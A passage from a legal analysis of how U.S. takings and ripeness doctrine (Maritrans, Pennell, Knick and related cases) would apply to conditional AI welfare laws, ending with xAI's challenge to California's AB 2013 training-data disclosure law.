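A company buying barges in 1987 could have learned that the Coast Guard had once proposed the same rule that Congress later enacted. The main issue in *Maritrans, Inc. v. United States* (Hodges 1999) was whether this amounted to notice. Hodges held that it did not, relying mostly on what people in the industry had believed at the time.

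Admiral Joel Sipes, an expert witness for Maritrans, said that if a company planning a similar purchase had asked him in 1988, he would not have told it to expect a double-hull rule. The government's own witnesses did little to contradict him. Henry Marcus, a professor at MIT, knew of nobody in the industry who had predicted between 1981 and 1987 that the government would apply such a rule to existing vessels, and he could not name an article or book that predicted it. David St. Amand, another government expert, knew of no article from those years that criticized the Academy study or called for a second look. The head of Maritrans testified that he had thought the proposal "was dead." The lenders, underwriters, accountants and law firms that assessed the company's risks had not foreseen the rule.

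Some evidence did suggest that the law was foreseeable. The Coast Guard apparently still thought double hulls were a good idea, some owners were building double-hulled vessels voluntarily, and another government witness described episodes in maritime history that might have suggested such a rule was coming. Hodges called these "loosely connected considerations." In his view, they showed only that the law was theoretically predictable, while the test was whether it had been reasonably foreseeable. He added that a judge with hindsight should not claim to see more than the experts who had studied the question when money was at stake.

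The testimony supports that conclusion, especially because so much of it came from the government's side. But the industry's confidence depended on no large spill occurring. The Academy had found that replacing existing barges cost too much, not that double hulls were ineffective, and a disaster was likely to change how Congress weighed that cost. A careful investor might have put a modest probability on a spill large enough to revive the proposal. Hodges did not ask how high that probability had to be to count as notice.

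The government might have done better under the three questions in *Commonwealth Edison*, which the Federal Circuit decided two years later. The last requires only that an owner could have foreseen an extension of existing law as reasonably possible, and a rule that an agency had formally proposed seems to meet that test. But when Maritrans's case reached the Federal Circuit in 2003, the court did not apply those questions. It upheld Hodges's finding because the government had not shown that the finding was clearly wrong. The case is therefore a useful example for an AI company to cite, but another judge could decide differently on similar evidence.

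| Owner and date of purchase | What the owner expected | What the owner could have known | Court's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1973 | Permission to fill marsh | Permits already required; some refusals on environmental grounds; warning in the contract | Unreasonable |
| Love Terminal Partners, 1999 and 2003 | Repeal of flight limits | Stalled repeal bill; favorable study; partial loosening in 1997 | Probably unreasonable, and not protected anyway |
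| Maritrans, 1987 | Full working life for single-hull barges | Double-hull proposal withdrawn after a study of its costs | Reasonable |

Good and Maritrans differ mainly in what officials were doing when each bought. When Good bought in 1973, the Corps was already refusing some permits for environmental reasons. By the time Maritrans bought in 1987, the Coast Guard had studied requiring double hulls and dropped the idea. That arguably gave Maritrans more reason for confidence than if nobody had ever raised it, because the government had looked at the cost of replacing existing barges and decided not to require replacement.

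A failed AI welfare bill could have the same effect. Suppose a legislature considers restrictions on training in 2027, a commission reports that the evidence of suffering is weak and the cost high, and the sponsors withdraw the bill in 2028. A company that starts a large training run in 2030 could cite the report to show that it reasonably expected no such rules. If the legislature then enacted them in 2033, the earlier attempt might help the company more than the government. A conditional statute avoids part of this problem because it remains in force until the legislature repeals it, even if officials repeatedly find that its condition has not been met.

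### Whether passing the law took anything

Although Hodges agreed that Maritrans had reasonable expectations, he dismissed its case in 1999. The company said the law's passage had harmed it immediately, because buyers and lenders knew that the barges would have shorter working lives. Hodges replied that Maritrans had lost value but could still use its barges exactly as before, and that the Fifth Amendment does not require payment for takings "scheduled to take place in the future." He compared the company to a landowner whose property loses value because the government builds a highway nearby, rather than one whose land the government takes for the road, though he admitted that the distinction was not entirely comfortable.

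Denison (2000), in *Does The Oil Pollution Act Of 1990 Rise To The Level Of A Taking?*, criticized the dismissal for leaving Maritrans free to sue again as each barge retired, when the court could have held that preventing oil spills justified the burden on owners. She also objected to measuring the loss only by comparing values before and after the law, because that ignored the up to 25 years' notice the law gave owners. She warned that, under that approach, any law that phases out a use of property would invite a takings claim.

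Denison used *notice* in a different sense from the one in the expectations factor. A phase-in gives owners notice of a restriction after they have invested, so it cannot show that they should have expected the restriction when they bought. It does reduce their loss, by giving them time to earn back their money, change the property or sell it. The later Maritrans decisions show how much this can help a government that has lost on the expectations factor.

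### Eight barges and the years left to use them

Maritrans asked Hodges to reconsider, pointing out that it had already sold, refitted or lost several barges. He agreed to hear the claim for eight of them and held a trial in 2001 on how much the law had cost the company.

In 2000 Maritrans had sold five of these barges for a total of $13.7 million, after using them for 13 years. It had assigned them a purchase price of $14.8 million in 1987. A sixth barge had been in a collision, and the insurance paid $7.8 million, slightly more than the barge had cost. Maritrans was fitting the other two with double hulls to keep them in service, at a cost of about $14 million per barge, well above the $8 million it had paid for each.

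Using the company's own figures, Hodges calculated that the law had reduced the value of the eight barges by 13.1 percent. He put their value without the law at $93.8 million and compared it with $81.5 million, the total of what Maritrans had received from sales and insurance and the profits it made during the phase-out.

The comparison looks uneven because his table describes the $93.8 million as profits after 2005, while the $81.5 million includes profits from earlier years, which Maritrans would have earned with or without the law. By this method, four of the five barges Maritrans sold were worth more with the restriction than without it. Counting the phase-out profits on both sides for those five gives about $46 million with the law and $76 million without it, a loss of roughly 39 percent. That is three times his figure but still below the 50 percent mentioned in *CCA Associates*. Maritrans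 would probably have lost anyway, and on appeal it did not offer an alternative calculation based on its own numbers.

In *Maritrans Inc. v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit agreed that the government had not taken the eight barges. Judge Schall first rejected the company's argument that the law was a per se taking because it removed all of a barge's value after its retirement date. As in the coal case *Rith Energy*, an owner cannot separate the years after a restriction from the profitable years before it. Maritrans had earned income from the barges and recovered most of what it paid for them, and Congress had allowed it to keep operating them if it added second hulls.

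The company also lost under the Penn Central test. Schall upheld the finding that the company had reasonably expected to avoid a double-hull rule, but wrote that this "does not help it" because the other two factors favored the government. The financial loss was small, and Congress had spread the burden across the whole industry, which profited from carrying oil and created the risk of spills.

Schall distinguished a 1990 case about a poultry quarantine. The government had restricted the sale of birds during an outbreak of avian flu, and one family had to sell its flock for slaughter although tests showed the birds were healthy. The court found a taking because the family's birds did not pose the danger that the government was trying to stop. Single-hull barges, however carefully Maritrans ran them, did pose the danger that the rules against them were meant to prevent.

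An AI welfare rule could resemble either case. If there is good evidence that a company's system can suffer, the company is in much the same position as Maritrans, because the legislature wants to restrict the use that causes the harm. But a legislature that is unsure which systems can suffer might restrict all of them. A company that later showed its system could not suffer would compare itself to the family with the healthy birds. The legislature could reduce the risk of such claims by letting companies apply for an exemption.

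A phase-in may be especially useful to a government regulating AI because models have short commercial lives. Suppose a model costs $2 billion and would earn $1.2 billion a year for three years. If a ban on using it starts on the day of its release, the company earns nothing. If the ban starts two years later, the company earns $2.4 billion, which is two-thirds of the revenue it expected and more than it spent. The barges could have worked for about 60 years, so Congress had to allow a much longer phase-in to give their owners a similar chance to recover their investment.

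Any suffering by the systems the law is meant to protect would continue during the delay, and a two-year phase-in would cover most of that model's commercial life. Congress accepted a similar tradeoff when it let single-hull vessels carry oil for up to 25 more years. A legislature that thought AI suffering was likely and severe might prefer to act at once and accept a greater risk of having to pay compensation.

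### Seven barges whose owner could sue at once

Maritrans dropped its claims over 22 of the smaller barges but kept its claims over seven that it had not sold or refitted. Hodges had dismissed those seven claims as premature. Schall reversed that part of the decision, using a two-part test from a 1967 Supreme Court case. Under that test, a court considers whether the dispute is fit to decide now and whether waiting would cause hardship.

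The dispute was fit to decide because Congress had set each barge's retirement date by statute and given officials no discretion over whether or when it would retire. The court therefore knew with reasonable certainty what Maritrans could do with each barge before and after its date. As for hardship, an early ruling would spare the company years of uncertainty.

Schall also found that the law had injured Maritrans immediately. On the day Congress passed it, the working lives of the single-hull barges fell from 60 years to between five and 25, and their present value fell too. He relied on a 1991 case about billboards in Raleigh, North Carolina. The city had restricted the size of signs in 1983 and given owners five and a half years to comply. One company sued a month after the grace period ended. The appeals court held that it was too late, because state law allowed three years to sue and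 the claim had arisen in 1983, when the ordinance cut the useful life of the company's signs from 30 years to five and a half.

The ruling gave Maritrans a hearing on the seven barges, but Schall told the trial court to apply his reasoning about the other eight to them. A law can lower a property's value enough for the owner to sue immediately, but not enough for the owner to win.

An AI welfare law with fixed dates would probably lead to early lawsuits for the same reasons, and it could also prevent late ones. Dyk wrote in *Love Terminal* that a takings claim against a statute arises when Congress enacts it, and owners have six years to sue the United States. If Congress passed a law in 2027 that banned certain uses of existing models from 2035, their owners might have to sue by 2033, two years before the ban began. The government would then learn what the law might cost while Congress still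 had time to amend it.

Dyk also suggested that the Love Field investors probably could not have challenged the original flight limits, because they owned nothing at the airport when Congress passed them in 1980. The same reasoning would bar an AI company from claiming that a 2027 statute had taken a model it trained in 2030. That would protect the government far more than treating notice as one of three factors. But the remark was not necessary to the decision and is hard to reconcile with *Palazzolo*.

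A conditional AI welfare rule differs from the Oil Pollution Act in the respect that mattered most to Schall. A company could not tell from the rule's text when its duties would begin, or whether they ever would, because officials or scientists must first decide that the condition has been met. Until they do, a court could reasonably call a suit premature. But if investors lowered their valuation of the company's models as soon as the law passed, the company could still claim the kind of immediate loss that Schall recognized.

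## San Jose rent control and later cases: when a conditional rule can be challenged

A company that objects to a conditional AI welfare rule might sue as soon as the legislature enacts it, years before any duty begins. In *Pennell v. City of San Jose* (1988), landlords similarly challenged a provision that let officials hold down rents for poor tenants, although there was no evidence that an official had ever used it. The Supreme Court held that it was too early to decide whether the provision was a taking. Courts would probably also find a takings claim against an AI welfare rule premature until the rule's condition is met. But some other claims could proceed sooner, and filing deadlines might lead companies to sue early anyway.

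### A hardship clause with no record of use

San Jose's 1979 rent ordinance let a landlord raise a sitting tenant's rent by up to 8 percent a year without a hearing. If the landlord wanted more and the tenant objected, a hearing officer used seven factors to decide whether the increase was reasonable. Six concerned the landlord's finances, the apartment and the rental market, and the seventh was hardship to the tenant. The officer had to consider hardship but did not have to reduce the increase because of it.

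Richard Pennell, who owned 109 rental units, and an association of apartment owners sued the city. They accepted that it could prevent excessive rents, but they objected to the hardship clause, which let an officer cut a rent that was already reasonable under the other six factors. They argued that this made landlords pay for help to the poor that taxpayers should fund.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the city in an opinion by Chief Justice Rehnquist. He held that the landlords had *standing*, meaning that they faced a real enough injury to sue. Members of the association had many tenants who might qualify for hardship, so the city would probably enforce the clause against some of those members. But their takings claim was premature because the record contained no evidence that an officer had ever reduced a rent because of hardship. Takings cases depend heavily on their facts, so Rehnquist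 wanted to know how the clause had affected an actual rent before judging it.

A conditional AI welfare rule works in much the same way, because its burden depends on a later official decision that may never come. In one respect, an AI company would have a weaker case for an early ruling than the landlords did. San Jose's clause was already in force, and a landlord who asked for a 9 percent increase could have faced it at the next hearing, whereas a developer faces no restriction under a rule that hasn't been triggered.

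The company's case would be stronger in another respect. Nobody could predict how much a San Jose hearing officer would take off a particular rent, but an AI welfare statute might impose a specific ban on every covered model 90 days after an official finding. A court could then understand the rule's effect in advance, and would be uncertain only about whether and when the rule would apply.

### Why Scalia would have decided at once

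Justice Scalia, joined by Justice O'Connor, thought the takings claim was ready and that the landlords should win it. Pennell's complaint was that the hardship clause was invalid every time an officer used it, so facts about a particular building would not help. A court needs to know the property and the loss only when an owner complains that a rule costs too much. Scalia wrote that nobody would make landlords wait for an example if the ordinance had let officers consider a landlord's race. He also pointed out that officers did not have to state how much of a reduction was due to hardship, so landlords might never be able to produce the evidence the Court wanted.

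Scalia was right that courts can decide some takings claims before a rule is applied, but fewer claims are now of that kind. He relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Agins v. City of Tiburon* (1980), which treated a zoning law as a taking if it did not "substantially advance" a legitimate public interest. The Court abandoned that test in *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005) because a law's effectiveness does not show how heavily it burdens an owner. Most regulatory takings claims now depend on the *Penn Central* factors, and courts need facts to apply them. The main exception is a per se claim. If an AI welfare rule required every developer to hand over a copy of its weights after the trigger, a company could argue that the court did not need facts about its losses.

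Scalia's view of the merits might help a government defend an AI welfare rule. He thought ordinary land-use rules were fair because the owner's use of the property causes the problem the rule addresses. He argued that landlords do not cause their tenants' poverty any more than grocers do. If AI systems can suffer, the companies that train and run them would cause that suffering. The same reasoning would not justify making one developer pay to preserve models that another had abandoned.

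### Losses that begin with the announcement

A company would probably complain first that the new law had made its models less valuable. *Danforth v. United States* (1939) is the main obstacle to that claim. After the Mississippi flood of 1927, Congress approved a plan to let extreme floods spread across a strip of Missouri land between the riverside levee and a new levee about five miles back. Danforth owned land in the strip. When the government later went to court to buy the right to flood his land, he wanted interest from May 15, 1928, the day Congress passed the law. He argued that the taking had occurred that day because the plan had immediately reduced the land's value.

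The Court refused to date the taking from the law's passage. It called changes in value caused by legislation "incidents of ownership", and held that a law authorizing the government to acquire property does not take it, because Congress may repeal the law, change it or fail to fund it. The Court also rejected Danforth's later dates, when the government began and finished building the new levee, because the riverside levee was still at its full height and protected his land from destructive floods as much as before.

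In *Agins*, the city of Tiburon, California, started proceedings to buy five acres of land overlooking San Francisco Bay and dropped them the following year. The owners argued that the abandoned attempt was itself a taking. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that owners must accept fluctuations in value while a government decides, "absent extraordinary delay".

An AI company that could show only a lower valuation would have trouble bringing a takings claim under these decisions. A legislature can repeal a conditional rule before it restricts anyone, much as Congress could have dropped the flood plan. But Danforth was going to be paid for the flooding rights, and the dispute over the date affected only the interest on that payment, whereas an AI company would have no promise of payment. The Federal Circuit also treated the fall in the value of single-hull barges as an immediate injury in *Maritrans*,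 where the statute fixed the barges' retirement dates. An AI welfare rule resembles that statute more closely as its trigger becomes more certain.

The exception for extraordinary delay could matter too. Suppose a statute requires a commission to decide by 2029 whether certain systems can suffer, and the commission postpones its decision until 2036. Customers avoid those systems for seven years, which is longer than most models stay on the market. The Court has not said how long a delay must be to count as extraordinary, but a company selling those systems would have a better argument after seven years than one that sued in the first month. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting a firm deadline and stating what happens if the commission misses it.

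### What enactment alone can take

The company could describe its suit as a facial challenge, like the one in *Connolly*. It would then have to show that merely enacting the statute took its property. The owners in *Agins* could make only this argument against the city's zoning because they had never submitted a building plan, so nobody knew what the city would approve. They lost because the zoning still allowed one to five houses on their land. In his *Pennell* opinion, Scalia quoted a 1987 decision that called such claims "an uphill battle," since the owner must show that the law removes all economically viable use of the property.

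A conditional AI welfare rule does not restrict any use of a model until the rule is triggered. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion, and a ban would make it worthless. If buyers think the ban has a 30 percent chance of taking effect, the model's price should fall by about 30 percent, to $700 million, when the law passes, but the owner can still use the model as before. The Federal Circuit knew of no taking where the loss was less than 50 percent. For enactment alone to cause a 50 percent loss, buyers would have to think the ban had a 50 percent chance of taking effect, or a higher chance if the ban would leave the model with some value.

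A court could dismiss this claim as premature, as in *Pennell*, or reject it on the merits, as in *Agins*. Either way, the company would receive nothing and could sue again after the trigger occurs. A ruling on the merits would be somewhat more useful to the government, because it would settle that enacting the statute was not a taking.

### After the trigger: the need for a final decision

An as-applied challenge is a claim that a law is invalid as enforced against a particular owner. Until 2019, an owner could bring such a takings claim against a local government in federal court only after the government had made a final decision about the property and the owner had sought compensation in state court. The second requirement often ended the case, because an owner who lost in state court usually could not raise the same claim again in federal court.

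The U.S. Supreme Court's *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) removed the state court requirement. A Pennsylvania township had ordered all cemeteries to open to the public during daylight hours, including a small family graveyard on Rose Mary Knick's land. Five justices held that she could go to federal court as soon as the township took her property without paying. The case did not change the final-decision requirement.

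Two years later, in *Pakdel v. City and County of San Francisco* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court explained how little an owner must do to meet that requirement. San Francisco let the owners of shared buildings convert them into condominiums if they offered lifetime leases to any tenants. A couple agreed to the condition, and the city approved their conversion. Months later, they asked the city to excuse them from the lease or pay them for it, but the city refused both requests. The Ninth Circuit held that their claim was not ripe because they had not asked at the proper stage.

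The Supreme Court disagreed in an unsigned opinion. It called the final-decision requirement "relatively modest" and said an owner must show only that there is no question about how the rule applies to the property. The couple had to grant the lease or face enforcement, so their claim was ripe. But a claim can be unripe if the government still has a way to clarify or change its decision. The Court added that an owner's mistakes during the process might count against the owner when a court decides the merits or the amount of compensation.

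Under that approach, an as-applied claim against an AI welfare rule would have to wait for the trigger, because until then officials have not decided whether the rule applies to anyone. If the rule then banned a use without exceptions, a company could probably sue right away. If the rule allowed exemptions, the company would first have to apply for one and get an answer. One clear refusal might be enough, even if the company had missed the agency's deadline. An exemption process would therefore delay some suits and give the court better information about which systems the government meant to restrict.

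A ripe claim can still fail before the company can gather evidence. In the Ninth Circuit's *1210 Cacique Street, LLC v. City of Santa Barbara* (2026), a company said that a city rule capping rent increases at 10 percent when a mobile home changed hands had reduced the value of its mobile home park by 92.5 percent, or nearly $7 million. Santa Barbara had adopted an identical cap in the 1980s, which the Ninth Circuit struck down in 1986. The Supreme Court undercut that ruling in 1992, but the city still had no such cap when the company bought the park in 2018, although it controlled rents in other ways.

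Two of the three judges upheld the dismissal of the suit. They assumed the company had lost 92.5 percent, but held that it should have foreseen the cap's return because the cap had existed before and served the same purpose as the rent rules still in force. They also viewed rent control as an ordinary adjustment of economic benefits and burdens. Judge Miller dissented, arguing that if *Palazzolo* prevents an existing rule from automatically defeating a claim, the mere possibility of a future rule should not defeat one either. He also thought an investor might reasonably have relied on the mayor's 2006 statement that the city's lawyers could not get around the 1986 ruling.

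Miller's first point is convincing, and the decision is not binding precedent. But if other courts follow the majority, notice could help a government more than the earlier cases suggest. The government could cite a conditional statute at the start of the case and win without a trial, even against a company that had lost nearly everything.

The decision also complicates *Maritrans*, where an abandoned proposal did not count as notice. The Coast Guard had dropped its proposal because of the cost, while Santa Barbara had given up its cap because a court forced it to. If a court strikes down an early AI welfare law and the legal obstacle later disappears, the old law may still count as notice.

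### Claims that do not depend on a taking

A company might also argue that a duty to publish AI welfare reports forces it to speak, that an AI welfare law is too vague for a developer to know what it forbids, or that federal law overrides a state's rules. Courts can decide such claims before a takings claim is ready. In *Pennell*, the U.S. Supreme Court postponed the takings question but decided claims that the ordinance was irrational and treated landlords unequally. It rejected both because protecting tenants from hardship was a legitimate aim.

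These claims can still be premature if they concern duties that may never begin. In *Texas v. United States* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a 1995 Texas law that let a state official choose from ten sanctions against a school district that missed the state's standards. The more severe ones included appointing an outsider who could overrule the district's elected board. Texas needed federal approval for changes that affected voting, and it asked a court to declare that two of the sanctions would never affect voting.

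The Court, in an opinion by Justice Scalia, refused to decide because a claim is not ripe if it depends on future events that may not happen as expected, or at all. Before Texas could impose these sanctions, a district would have to fail, the official would have to try milder measures, and those would have to fail too. Texas could not name a district where this was likely. Even if the sanctions had been more likely, Scalia wrote, the Court would have lacked "sufficient confidence in our powers of imagination" to rule on every possible use of the law in advance.

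Texas also faced little hardship from waiting, because the law did not require it to do anything yet. Scalia contrasted this with a 1967 case in which drug companies could sue before the government enforced federal labeling rules, because they had to change their labels or risk criminal penalties.

A company might therefore be able to challenge some duties in an AI welfare statute immediately but not others. Suppose a law requires developers to publish an annual welfare report from 2027 and bans certain training methods if a commission later finds good evidence of suffering. A company could bring a speech claim against the reporting duty before the first report is due, much as xAI sued California in 2025 shortly before a disclosure law took effect. A vagueness claim against the training ban would be more like Texas's case. A claim that federal law overrides the ban would raise a more purely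 legal question, but a court might still wait to see whether the commission makes that finding.

Early suits of this kind may threaten the law more than an early takings claim would. If the company wins, the court can block the provision instead of making the government pay for it. Notice is also no defense, because a company can challenge a restriction on its speech even if it knew about the restriction ten years in advance. To avoid early litigation, a legislature could leave out immediate duties, but it would then lose the information that reports might provide and the evidence of regulation that helps the government under *Appolo Fuels* and similar cases.

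### Deadlines that start at enactment

Companies would have at least two ways to show standing early. They could show that they were already spending money to comply, such as on keeping training records, or that buyers or lenders valued their models less because of the law. *Pennell* suggests that a court may accept such an injury as real and still refuse to decide the takings claim.

Filing deadlines create a stronger incentive to sue. Courts in the Ninth Circuit start the limitation period for a facial takings claim on the day the government enacts the law. They follow *Levald, Inc. v. City of Palm Desert*, a 1993 rent control case in which the court reasoned that if enactment itself took the property, the owner's injury was complete on that day.

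The Ninth Circuit applied the filing deadline strictly in *California Association for the Preservation of Gamefowl v. County of Stanislaus* (2024). On November 16, 2017, the county banned people from keeping roosters noncommercially in certain areas. An owners' association sued in September 2020. The state's limitation period applies to federal claims against local governments, and in California it is two years, so the facial takings claim was about ten months late. The association could hardly claim it was unaware of the ordinance, because it had commented on the proposal before the county adopted it. An AI company that testifies against a welfare bill would create similar evidence that it knew about the rule.

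An owner can be too late to bring a facial claim and too early to bring an as-applied claim. The Ninth Circuit (2008) held that this was true of Besaro, a mobile home park whose 2006 amended complaint challenged a rent ordinance that its city had enacted in 1992. If California enacted a conditional AI welfare law on January 1, 2027, a company that waited until 2030 to sue could be in the same position. Its facial claim would have expired around the start of 2029, and its as-applied claim would not be ripe until the law's condition was met.

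*Knick* may have made this problem more common. Under the older rule, an owner often had to go through state court first, which could delay the start of the limitation period. In *Golden Gate Hotel Ass'n v. City and County of San Francisco*, a hotel owners' group sued in 1991 over a 1979 ordinance. California offered no way to claim money for a regulatory taking until 1987, so in 1979 the group had no state remedy to try first. The Ninth Circuit held that the claim had been ripe since 1979 and that the suit was too late. Since *Knick*, owners suing a local government don't have to try state court first, so this reasoning would apply even where the state offers compensation.

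Facial claims usually fail, and an as-applied claim remains available after the trigger, but an owner who misses the deadline for a facial claim may still lose the chance to recover part of its loss. In *Hacienda Valley Mobile Estates v. City of Morgan Hill* (2003), the Ninth Circuit explained that a claim is facial if the loss comes solely from the existence of the law. The model in the scope-of-the-project example fell in value from $1 billion to $400 million at enactment and to $200 million at the trigger. If its owner sued only after the trigger, the government could say that the first $600 million belonged to a facial claim that had expired. The owner could again argue that both losses came from the same restriction, but with that much money at stake, its lawyers might advise it to file early in case the argument failed.

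The deadline is hardest to justify for a company that did not yet own anything the law affected. A developer that trained its first model in 2030 could not have sued over that model by 2029. WMA (2010), a trade group for mobile home park owners, argued in a brief to the Ninth Circuit that a new owner's time to sue should not start before it acquires the property. That seems fairer, and it fits *Palazzolo* better than a rule that lets the claim expire before the owner has anything to lose. The rooster case did not address this situation, because the association had been there from the start.

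Congress could reduce the pressure to sue early by passing a statute that starts the limitation period for every takings claim at the trigger. A state legislature has less control because federal law determines when a federal claim arises, even though state law sets the length of the period.

### Compensation instead of an injunction

A company would often prefer an *injunction*, a court order that blocks enforcement, to money years later, but it would rarely get one in a takings case. The majority in *Knick* reasoned that a court has no basis for stopping the government if the owner can obtain compensation afterward. The Court had applied the same reasoning in *Monsanto* when it left the pesticide law in force.

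Chief Justice Roberts explained in *Knick* that until the 1870s, an owner usually had no general way to claim the value of property the government had taken. The owner could sue the responsible official for trespass, and a court that found the law unconstitutional could order the government off the land. Once state courts began to allow suits for compensation, they stopped issuing these orders. In 1887, Congress let owners bring similar claims against the federal government.

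The protections in an AI welfare rule would therefore normally stay in force during a takings suit and even after the company won. The legislature would then have to decide whether they were worth the cost. Repealing the rule would only limit the compensation owed. If a ban amounted to a taking from 2032 until its repeal in 2035, the government would still owe compensation for those three years, plus interest.

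Justice Thomas joined the majority in *Knick* but criticized what he called the "sue me" approach, in which a government restricts property first and leaves the owner to sue for payment. In his view, the Constitution makes payment a condition of the taking. But he doubted that a court should block an entire program when only one owner has sued.

If a state provides no adequate way to claim compensation, the reason for refusing an injunction no longer applies, but such gaps are uncommon. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, every state except Ohio lets owners sue directly for the value of property the government has taken. In Ohio, an owner can ask a court to make the government begin formal proceedings to buy the property.

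State AI laws could still raise the problem because states, unlike the township sued in Knick, have sovereign immunity, which usually prevents federal courts from making a state itself pay damages. A company challenging a state welfare rule would therefore generally have to seek compensation in the state's own courts. If those courts had awarded compensation only for land and other physical property, the company could argue that they offered no adequate remedy for lost rights in model weights, and ask a federal judge to stop state officials from enforcing the rule. A legislature could weaken that argument by writing a compensation procedure into the statute and stating that it covers weights and trade secrets.

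## xAI v. Bonta: an AI developer's claim that it had no notice

An AI developer has argued in court that it had no notice of a law affecting its property. In *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI, which makes the Grok models, is trying to stop California from enforcing Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The dispute is partly about what an AI company could reasonably have expected in 2023, though the law does not concern AI welfare. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law, for reasons that did not depend on notice, and xAI has appealed.

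### From bill to lawsuit

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop each system, covering at least twelve topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the list from the court's order. The topics include who owns or supplied the data, roughly how many data points it contains, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer cleaned it.

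xAI began developing its models in March and April 2023, according to xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). California legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models released since January 1, 2022, well over two years before it became law.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, which was 15 months after the signing and three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short disclosure that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their own summaries without suing.

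### What xAI says it expected

xAI's main takings argument is that forced disclosure is a per se taking, because a trade secret stops being property once rivals know it. Its fallback is the Penn Central test, although it reserves the right to ask the Supreme Court to overrule that decision. The argument about expectations belongs to the fallback.

xAI points out that it was investing in its datasets well before anyone introduced the bill. At that time, both California and federal law protected trade secrets, and the company says it expected the protection to last. It quotes a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a county that sold a woman's home over a tax debt and kept the surplus. The Court held that a government may not "extinguish a property interest that it recognizes everywhere else" to avoid paying for it. xAI argues that California is doing this by protecting trade secrets against everyone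 except itself. It also cites *Murr* for the principle that states do not have unlimited power to shape what owners may expect.

The weak point in xAI's claim is that its expectation of secrecy rests only on general statutes. Nobody promised it that training data would stay secret. In Monsanto's case, the company could rely on an explicit promise of secrecy but not on a general trade secrets statute. xAI's position is still better than Monsanto's was before 1972, because the government had been regulating pesticides for decades and had hardly begun to regulate generative AI.

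xAI's timing argument also gets weaker with each new model. In its motion, xAI treats early 2023 as the relevant date, but it has released most of its models since then.

| Model | First public release | Status of AB 2013 at release | Claim of no notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Not yet introduced | Strong |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Before the legislature | Weaker |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Signed five months earlier | Weak |
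| Grok-4 | July 2025 | Signed ten months earlier | Weak |

A court following *Monsanto* might separate the models this way, since Justice Blackmun measured expectations from the day the company handed over its data. The nearest equivalent here is the day xAI offered a model to Californians. xAI could answer that it may have collected some of the data used to train Grok-4 in 2023, so describing the newer model would expose older secrets. California could reply that xAI knew the law's terms by July 2025 and chose to release Grok-4 there anyway, much as Monsanto kept submitting data after 1978.

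### Whether a new industry should expect regulation

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argues that xAI's expectation was unreasonable from the start. Hattingh writes for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. In his view, American law has always balanced commercial secrets against the public's interest in information, and California already requires disclosures about the chemicals in cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. There was also no tradition of protecting high-level summaries of AI training data, because the information was new. Regulation of the industry was "in its infancy" when xAI started investing, so the company could not reasonably rule out more.

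California made much the same argument to the court. According to xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which the company filed in a different case, the state conceded that generative AI was novel but said xAI "should have expected" more scrutiny from regulators.

This reverses the usual argument about highly regulated industries. Courts have held that pension funds and coal companies should expect new rules because they are already heavily regulated, while Hattingh thinks AI companies should expect them because they have so few rules. If both arguments are right, few companies could reasonably expect the law to stay the same. Companies in an old industry with a few stable rules still could, since Hattingh thinks trade secrets are strongest where legal expectations are well established.

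A second difficulty is how specific the expectation has to be. A company founded in 2023 should have expected *some* regulation of AI, but it is harder to say whether it should have expected to publish a list of its data sources. Musser describes two bills in Congress that might have been a warning. A 2020 bill would have made AI companies keep detailed reports when their models were used in decisions about individuals, and a 2021 bill would have stopped companies from using trade secrecy to shield algorithms in criminal cases. Neither would have required a public summary of training data. The judge in *Maritrans* distinguished rules that were theoretically predictable from those that were reasonably foreseeable, and on that reasoning xAI would have a respectable argument that it had no notice.

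Hattingh also argues that, while the industry is young, legislators have "a window to regulate trade secrets" in a way that encourages appropriate expectations. Once companies have built their strategies around a legal rule, their reliance makes the rule harder to change. He is writing about transparency, but the same reasoning supports enacting a conditional AI welfare rule early.

His two arguments are in some tension. If developers should have expected regulation in 2023 without any warning, a legislature gains little by warning them. The window for acting early matters only if developers' expectations become more settled while legislators do nothing, so that a company investing in 2035 could point to more than a decade of freedom from regulation that a company investing in 2023 could not. That seems plausible. If so, an early AI welfare law would mostly help by preventing future claims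 of settled expectations, because developers do not yet have a long period of freedom to rely on.

### The reach back to 2022

AB 2013 covers older models as well as new ones. Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen the takings claim, because whether a taking has occurred depends on what a developer could expect when it produced the information. The law firm Jones Walker makes the same point about developers who built their systems years ago with no notice of any duty to disclose.

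Hattingh accepts part of this. California can describe AB 2013 as a condition of doing business in the state, which a developer accepts by offering its product there. He considers that argument "considerably weaker" for past releases, since a company can no longer choose to withhold a model it released in 2023.

The January 2022 start date matters less to xAI than the company suggests in its motion, because it did not start developing anything until 2023. But the law also covers Grok-1 and Grok-2, which xAI released before the governor signed the bill. Like the phase-in for single-hull barges, the 15 months between the bill's signing and its effective date came too late to give xAI notice about those models.

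An AI welfare law that covered existing models would give companies the same argument. A legislature that wanted the full benefit of notice could apply the law only to models whose training began after enactment. But that would leave existing systems unprotected, and their owners might keep using them longer to avoid the new duties.

### What Judge Bernal decided

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for the Los Angeles area denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement during the lawsuit. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

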